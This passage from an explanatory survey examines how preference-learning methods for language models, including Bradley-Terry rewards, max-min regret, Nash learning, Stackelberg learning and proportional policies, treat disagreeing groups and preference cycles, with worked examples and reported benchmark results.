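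Adding 2 to all of the smaller group's rewards changes nothing in the data, because Bradley-Terry shares depend only on the gaps between rewards. But it changes the max-min choice from B to A. Adding 2 to the larger group's rewards instead would change the choice to C. How well the max-min rule protects a minority therefore depends on where we set each group's zero, which we can't learn from comparisons.

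Within a group, Bradley-Terry rewards let us say, for example, that the log-odds of choosing A over C are twice those of choosing A over B. Between groups, we can compare how consistently people choose, but we can't conclude that a reward gap of 1 matters equally to both groups or that one group likes A more than the other does. As Xing found with attention, comparisons don't separate how much people care from how reliably they express their preferences.

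### Regrets, products and normalization

Later methods remove some of this arbitrariness. Chidambaram and colleagues replace each group's reward with its regret, the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared policy. They minimize the largest regret. Any constant added to a group's rewards cancels in the subtraction, so the choice of shared policy no longer depends on the zero point.

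Regret still depends on the scale of each group's rewards. In the example, B has the smallest maximum regret, at 1. If we double the smaller group's rewards, B and C tie at 2, and if we triple them, C has the smallest. In the experiments, the method lowered the largest regret for any group from 4.14 with a single model to 3.44 in the personality test, and from 3.18 to 1.73 in the country test. Those figures are in units of the fitted rewards, so they show an improvement for the worst-off group only in those units.

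Halpern and colleagues mention multiplying the groups' rewards, a rule called Nash welfare, as a way to favor broad approval. Suppose one answer gives two equal-sized groups a reward of 2 each, and another gives one group 3 and the other 1. The averages are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so the rule picks the first answer. Unlike averaging, this rule makes the same choice if we double one group's rewards, because that multiplies every product by the same amount. But adding a constant to one group's rewards, which doesn't affect a choice made by averaging, can change the choice here. If we weight the groups by size and start with rewards whose lowest value is zero, the product is highest for B, but adding 2 to the smaller group's rewards makes it highest for A.

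We can also rescale each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1. This undoes both the doubling and the added constant, so in the example the average always favors A and the max-min rule always favors B. But the result now depends on which answers we include. Suppose we add an answer D, to which the larger group gives a reward of −8 and the smaller group 0. After rescaling, the larger group's rewards for A, B and C become 1, 0.9 and 0.8, while the smaller group's stay at 0, 0.5 and 1. The averages are now 0.60, 0.74 and 0.88, so adding an option that nobody wants has changed the best answer from A to C. A language model can always produce a worse answer, so the scale has no natural bottom.

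The unit-length types in Ge and colleagues' model are also a normalization. They make it possible to compute an average, but only by assuming that everyone cares equally in total. One can defend that assumption as equal treatment, like giving each voter one vote, but this defense is based on a view about fairness, not on the comparisons.

Developers can state such a view openly by choosing the weights themselves. If the smaller group has weight w in the original example, the averages are 2(1 − w) for A, 1 for B and 2w for C. A is best when w is below one half, and C is best when w is above it. No weight makes B strictly best, so a developer who wants the compromise needs a different rule. Explicit weights let others see and dispute the decision, though they don't measure how much each group cares.

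If the groups differ only in scale, it may be better not to separate them. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) considers patients who agree about which treatments are better but rate their pain on different scales. Its algorithm groups patients by the order of their preferences and lets the size of their ratings vary within a group. In simulations, it outperformed a method that assumed fixed ratings for each group when patients' scales differed, and did about as well when they didn't. The algorithm learns from numerical ratings, so the result doesn't carry over directly to pairwise choices. But a mixture of Bradley-Terry rewards has the same weakness as the fixed-ratings method, because it can split people who agree about everything into one group that chooses consistently and another that chooses less consistently.

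Sometimes we can avoid combining the rewards by offering users several answers. Cai and Zheng prove that some policy can generate k answers such that, whatever single answer a competitor offers, a random user prefers at least one of the k with probability at least k/(k + 1). That is two thirds for two answers and four fifths for four, and no method can guarantee more in general. In the example, showing both A and C gives everyone their favorite without comparing anyone's rewards. Offering several answers doesn't help when the system has to act once for everybody, and it gives users more to read.

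### Divided groups and thin data

Members of a group can disagree even when a single reward fits the group perfectly, so a perfect fit is no reason to stop dividing it. The nurses' table is embeddable, with A and B tied, as it would be if every nurse were indifferent between A and B. But we would get the same table if 16 of the 40 nurses ranked the answers C-A-B, 16 ranked them C-B-A, 4 ranked them A-B-C and 4 ranked them B-A-C. Every nurse would then have a firm preference between A and B, but the nurses' reward would still score the two equally.

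Smaller groups have less data, however. If we divide 100 votes on an evenly split pair among ten equal groups, the standard error of the log-odds rises from 0.2 for the whole group to about 0.63 for each subgroup.

If two equal groups have preferences close to an even split and their log-odds differ by d, the pooled estimate has a variance of 0.04 and a bias of d/2 for each group. Separate estimates don't have this bias, but each has a variance of 0.08. They are therefore more accurate on average when d²/4 is above 0.04. This happens when d is above 0.4, which is about the difference between shares of 0.45 and 0.55. A minority that cast only 10 of the 100 votes would need to differ from the rest by about 0.67 before its own estimate became more accurate. So the groups that a pooled reward represents worst often have too little data for a reliable reward of their own.

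One way around this is to let groups, or even individuals, share most of the reward. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that build everyone's reward from a few common components, such as brevity or caution, and estimate only how much each person values each one, so a handful of answers per person can be enough. The components still have to come from pooled data, and someone who cares about something the components miss will get the wrong reward however many questions they answer. Halpern and colleagues also report concerns that fitting a model closely to each user could narrow the information they see and reinforce their existing views.

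## Choosing a policy from pairwise preferences without a reward

Developers can also choose a policy directly from the table of preference shares, without fitting a reward. They need a model that can predict the shares even when no reward reproduces them, and a rule for choosing an answer when each one may lose to another.

### Vectors instead of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single reward. In the simplest version of their general preference model, the list has two numbers. If A's vector is (a₁, a₂) and B's is (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of A over B are

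a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B flips the sign of the formula's result, a property called skew-symmetry, so the shares preferring A over B and B over A add up to one. If every answer's second number is 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the first number as the reward.

The formula also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B, measured counterclockwise. A majority therefore prefers A to B if B lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from A. Three answers placed a third of a turn apart form a cycle, and these vectors reproduce the shares of Condorcet's three groups:

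| Answer | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.895 | 0 |
| B | −0.447 | 0.775 |
| C | −0.447 | −0.775 |

For A over B, the formula gives 0.895 × 0.775 = 0.69. This is log 2, so the share is 2/3. B over C and C over A give the same result.

Larger tables can need longer vectors. The full model splits each vector into pairs of numbers, applies the formula to each pair and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length 2m can reproduce any table of m answers with shares strictly between 0 and 1. We therefore can't learn anything about the group from a perfect fit with vectors that long, because the model can fit any other such table too.

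Earlier pairwise models take two answers as input together and predict which one people prefer. They can also represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 64 answers takes 2,016 predictions, and the result can depend on which answer comes first. The general preference model processes each answer separately, once, so it needs only 64 passes through the language model, the same as a reward model.

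### Tests of the general preference model

For work presented at the ICML conference in July 2025, Zhang and colleagues constructed four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The general preference model predicted every test preference correctly in all four sets, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% of them correctly.

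A reward can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, or 67%. Three of the reward model's four results are close to this limit, though the paper likens the model to random guessing. Because Zhang and colleagues built the cycles themselves, the experiment shows that the vectors can learn cycles but not that people's preferences contain any.

They also tested both models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. Using vectors instead of a reward raised the best average score from 74.85% to 82.29% with a small base model, Gemma-2B-it, and from 90.56% to 91.90% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cycles can't explain these gains, because each RewardBench prompt comes with one better and one worse answer. The comparisons therefore contain no cycles, and a reward could in principle get every one right. The vectors may be easier to train.

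The last test used each model's preferences to train Llama-3-8B-it over three rounds. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4-turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. SPPO is an existing training method, and GPO is the one Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Size of preference model, training method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, vectors | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, vectors |
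|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% |

The vectors give a higher win rate than Bradley-Terry in every row, but a lower length-controlled win rate. In the last row, answers average 3,249 tokens with the vectors and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from longer answers.

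### A reward plus a cycle

Two-number vectors can't represent a cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it. Every answer that the best one beats must lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Within that half-turn, each answer beats those further round, so they can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer vectors can represent some such combinations, but that for any fixed length, some cycles can't be represented together with an answer that beats everything in them.

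Their solution is to add a reward back in:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + (vector score of A against B).

This resembles the Hodge decomposition, which separates the part of the preferences that a reward can explain from the cycles. A reward can represent a dominant answer by scoring it high enough. Huang and colleagues tested this on constructed preferences in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Models first learned that the fourth answer wins, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%. That answer appears in three of the six pairs, and accuracy on the other three was still at chance. The models then learned the cycle. The combined model learned the fourth answer faster than vectors of length four alone and ended with higher accuracy. Vectors of length two alone never captured the cycle.

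The gains on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark, are small. With Gemma-2B-it, the combined model scored 57.63%, compared with 56.40% for the best vectors alone and 55.93% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 70.95%, compared with 70.08% and 70.10%. Design changes such as letting the vectors vary in length moved the Llama scores by up to a point in either direction, so the 0.85-point lead over Bradley-Terry isn't strong evidence that the combined model is better.

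In practice, the vector part also isn't always purely cyclic. That would require the vectors to average to zero, but Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model, whose vectors all have length 1. An answer's average vector score against the others then works like a second reward, so we can't use the size of the vector part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

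### A policy that no other policy beats

Developers with a table of shares still need a policy. In 2024, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats two policies as players in a game. Each policy generates an answer to the same prompt, and a random member of the group picks the better one. Each player's objective is to win as often as possible. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the solution is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. Kim and colleagues identify it with the maximal lottery, a voting rule that picks the winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

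Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. These majorities exceed one half by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15. In a three-way cycle, the solution gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Answer | Margin between the other two | Probability | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1/8 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.15 | 3/8 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.53 |

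To check this, suppose the opponent always writes B. It wins 30% of the time against A, 50% against itself and 55% against C, for an average of

1/8 × 0.30 + 3/8 × 0.50 + 1/2 × 0.55 = 0.50.

Always writing A or always writing C also wins exactly half the time, so no mixture of the three can do better.

If annotators compare the pairs equally often, a fitted reward ranks the answers by their Borda scores, which puts B last. Without a penalty, the policy trained on that reward always writes C, even though 55% of people prefer B to C. The Nash policy writes B often because B is the only answer that beats C.

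Since the probabilities depend on the other answers' margins, an answer's probability can fall when more people prefer it. If the share preferring B to C rises from 55% to 60%, the probabilities of A, B and C become 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, so B's probability falls from 37.5% to 33.3%. Reward learning without a penalty doesn't have this problem.

### When one answer takes everything

If there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always gives that answer. Any policy that sometimes gave another answer would lose more than half the time to one that always gave the winner. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, the policy must mix at least three answers. The policy can still give a single answer when some of the others form a cycle. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the policy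 always gives the fourth.

A majority of 51% can therefore decide every answer. In the earlier group, where 60% rank the options A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A, the Nash policy always outputs A, even though B is the compromise.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences, because a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. Like their theorem on cycles, this result concerns a small panel, so the variety in the policy's answers comes from sampling noise, not from what minorities want. If the whole population has an embeddable table with no ties, a Nash policy based on its exact shares would always give the same answer.

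### When dropping the reward changes little

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, compare the methods with the usual penalty included. They give each win a score that depends on the pair, such as the pair's log-odds. If the table is embeddable, these log-odds are differences in reward, and Nash learning returns the same policy as standard RLHF. If the table is close to embeddable, the two policies are close.

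For the pooled patients and nurses, we can calculate both policies, assuming that the reference model writes the three answers equally often:

| Method | A, B and C at β = 1 | A, B and C at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | 46.5%, 27.3%, 26.2% | 82.0%, 9.7%, 8.2% |
| Nash learning on log-odds | 46.5%, 26.8%, 26.7% | 81.7%, 7.6%, 10.7% |

With a strong penalty, the difference is negligible. With a weak one, B and C switch order. The policy then mostly produces A, so an answer's rank depends mainly on how it compares with A, and 38% of people prefer C to A while only 35% prefer B to A.

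Koriyama and Liang also propose a method that starts from one answer, draws the next with a probability that depends on the reference model and on how strongly people prefer the new answer to the current one, and repeats. At β = 1, this gives nearly the same percentages as Nash learning. They show that, near an embeddable table, the first step matches a reward-based policy and two steps capture most of the correction for cycles. If cycles are weak, many rounds of compute-intensive training may therefore add little.

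### Random answers, cost and the missing score

Pásztor and colleagues object that a random policy is a poor fit where people need consistency. Someone who asks the same medical question twice could get conflicting advice, with neither answer based on anything about that person. One reply is that language models already sample their answers, and that in a cycle, whatever fixed answer is chosen, a majority prefers some other answer. But the Nash guarantee holds only on average. In the example, the policy outputs C half the time, and 55% of people would rather have B each time.

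Koriyama and Liang raise a different objection. Nash learning optimizes a policy against the worst possible opponent, and they doubt that this pessimistic aim suits language models, which face no such opponent. A defender can answer that the opponent is only a way to find out whether people would prefer something else. This defense is stronger if people actually choose between rival answers than if they see only one.

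Training is also harder. Pásztor and colleagues note that each policy has to improve against an opponent that is changing at the same time, which can slow or prevent convergence. The general preference model reduces the computation needed for the comparisons but doesn't remove this difficulty.

Without a reward, developers also lose a score they can reuse. A reward lets them filter a dataset, choose the best of 64 answers or compare this month's model with last month's, all on one scale. When they have only pairwise preferences, whether an answer is the best of 64 may depend on the other 63, and there may be no best one. GPO partly restores the score. It rates each answer by its average log-odds of being preferred to other answers from the current model, then trains the model to write highly rated answers more often. These ratings work like rewards within a round, but developers have to recalculate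 them in the next round because the updated model writes different answers to compare against.

### Answering in turn

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomness by letting the players move in turn. In Stackelberg learning, a Leader writes an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to write one that people prefer. The Leader, knowing this, picks the answer that does best against its strongest rival. In the example, A gets 35% against C, B gets 30% against A, and C gets 45% against B, so the Leader always writes C and the Follower replies with B.

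If a user is still unhappy, the Follower can reply to its own last answer. After B it writes A, so the user sees the whole cycle in three tries. With Condorcet's three equal groups, a user's favorite appears within two tries 67% of the time and always appears within three. With independent draws from the Nash policy, it appears within two tries 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on preferences estimated from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated dialogues. The same preference model then judged the results:

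| Answers | Preferred to the original model's | Preferred to the Nash model's |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained model | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Nash-trained model | 72.1% | – |
| Leader | 73.4% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 59.4% |

The Follower has the advantage of a second attempt, but a second attempt isn't enough by itself. When Pásztor and colleagues asked the Nash-trained model to improve its own answers, the judge preferred the new ones only 49.3% of the time. It preferred the Follower's answers to the Leader's about 60% of the time. The judge model also guided training, so these numbers show how well each method matched that model's preferences, not whether people liked the answers.

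In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.83% to 35.04% for the Leader and to 44.57% for the Follower. On a test of how well models follow checkable instructions, the Leader improved from 67.46% to 71.71%, but the Follower fell to 61.92%. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the Follower's longer prompt caused the drop, because the untrained model also did worse when they used it as a Follower.

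### Answers in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to reflect how many people rank it first. Pairwise shares limit that number but don't determine it. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to every other answer, so the share who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest pairwise share. Kim and colleagues set each answer's probability proportional to this upper limit.

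In the cycle example, the limits are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.45, which add up to 1.10. Dividing each limit by 1.10 gives the probabilities. Since the true first-choice shares are no larger than the limits, each answer's probability is at least 1/1.10, or about 91%, of its first-choice share, whatever rankings produced the table.

| Method, without a penalty | Cycle (0.70, 0.55, 0.65) | 60% rank A-B-C, 40% rank B-C-A |
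|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | always C | always B |
| Nash learning | A 12.5%, B 37.5%, C 50% | always A |
| Stackelberg Leader | always C | always A |
| Proportional policy | A 32%, B 27%, C 41% | A 60%, B 40% |

The guarantee weakens when many contests are close. If ten answers are tied in every comparison, each has a limit of 0.5 and the limits add up to 5, so each answer is guaranteed only a fifth of its first-choice share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee more than 2/m of that share for every group when there are m answers, so a fifth is the best possible guarantee for ten answers.

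The method also restricts how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group with a share w of the population can't push its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2. But proportionality rules out always choosing the Condorcet winner, since always choosing a winner with 51% support would leave nothing for the other 49%. Kim and colleagues add a setting that lets developers move gradually from the proportional policy toward always writing the answer with the highest limit, which is the answer the Leader chooses in Stackelberg learning.

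On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, reward learning and Nash learning beat a uniformly random recommendation 78% and 77% of the time, but each never recommended at least one movie that some people ranked first. The proportional policy beat the random recommendation 60% of the time, and its probability of recommending each movie was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked that movie first. In a language model test on answers written for different levels of expertise, the method barely differed from direct preference optimization, with a win rate of 76.1% compared with 77.0% and a guaranteed fraction of 0.14 compared with 0.13. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise from the AI model that classified the answers.

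The method may not be desirable even when it works perfectly. In the 60/40 group, always writing A gives 60% of people their favorite. The proportional policy gives a random person their favorite only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, because its choice doesn't depend on who is asking. It treats the two sides more equally but satisfies fewer people on average. Proportionality also makes more sense for matters of taste than for facts, where it would give a wrong answer as often as people favor it.

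### Average welfare in the worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) judge methods by users' average satisfaction. Each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the utility gap multiplied by a number k that measures how decisive people are. A method's distortion is the average utility of the best answer divided by that of the method's policy, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best answer.

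Without a penalty, the distortion of Nash learning is at most k/(4t), where t = σ(k) − 1/2. For large k this is about k/2. To prove it, suppose a user gives utility a to the best answer and b to the policy's answer. Then

σ(k(a − b)) − 1/2 ≥ t·a − (k/4)·b.

If a is larger than b, the inequality holds because the logistic curve lies above the straight line from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1. If b is larger, it holds because the curve's slope is never more than k/4. After averaging over all users and all answers the policy writes, the left side can't be positive, since no answer beats the Nash policy more than half the time. Therefore t times the best answer's average utility is at most k/4 times the policy's average utility.

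No method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee a lower ratio when there are many answers. Suppose k is 20 and 5% of users give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 95% give that answer 0 and every other answer about 0.0053. All pairwise shares are then exactly one half, so no method can use them to identify the special answer. Its average utility is 0.05, while every other answer's is about 0.005, so picking another answer reduces average utility by a factor of 10, or k/2. This agrees with Halpern and colleagues, who describe the welfare guarantees of Nash learning as optimal.

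Reward learning can do worse. Keep k at 20 and consider four answers, with nearly all comparisons against C or D, which annotators see equally often:

| Share of users | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.08 | 0.0054 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

B has the highest Borda score, 0.502, compared with 0.501 for A and 0.500 for C and D. An unpenalized policy trained on the fitted reward therefore always writes B, although A's average utility is about 15 times as high. A is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy writes A. In similar examples with larger k, the ratio for reward learning gets close to k, which is twice the limit for Nash learning.

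These are worst cases, and the margins in the example are so thin that a few votes could reverse them. The Nash guarantee is also weak when people are decisive, since at k = 20 it ensures only a tenth of the best possible average. The analysis also assumes that one user's utility of 0.5 means as much as another's, which, as with group rewards, we can't check from comparisons.
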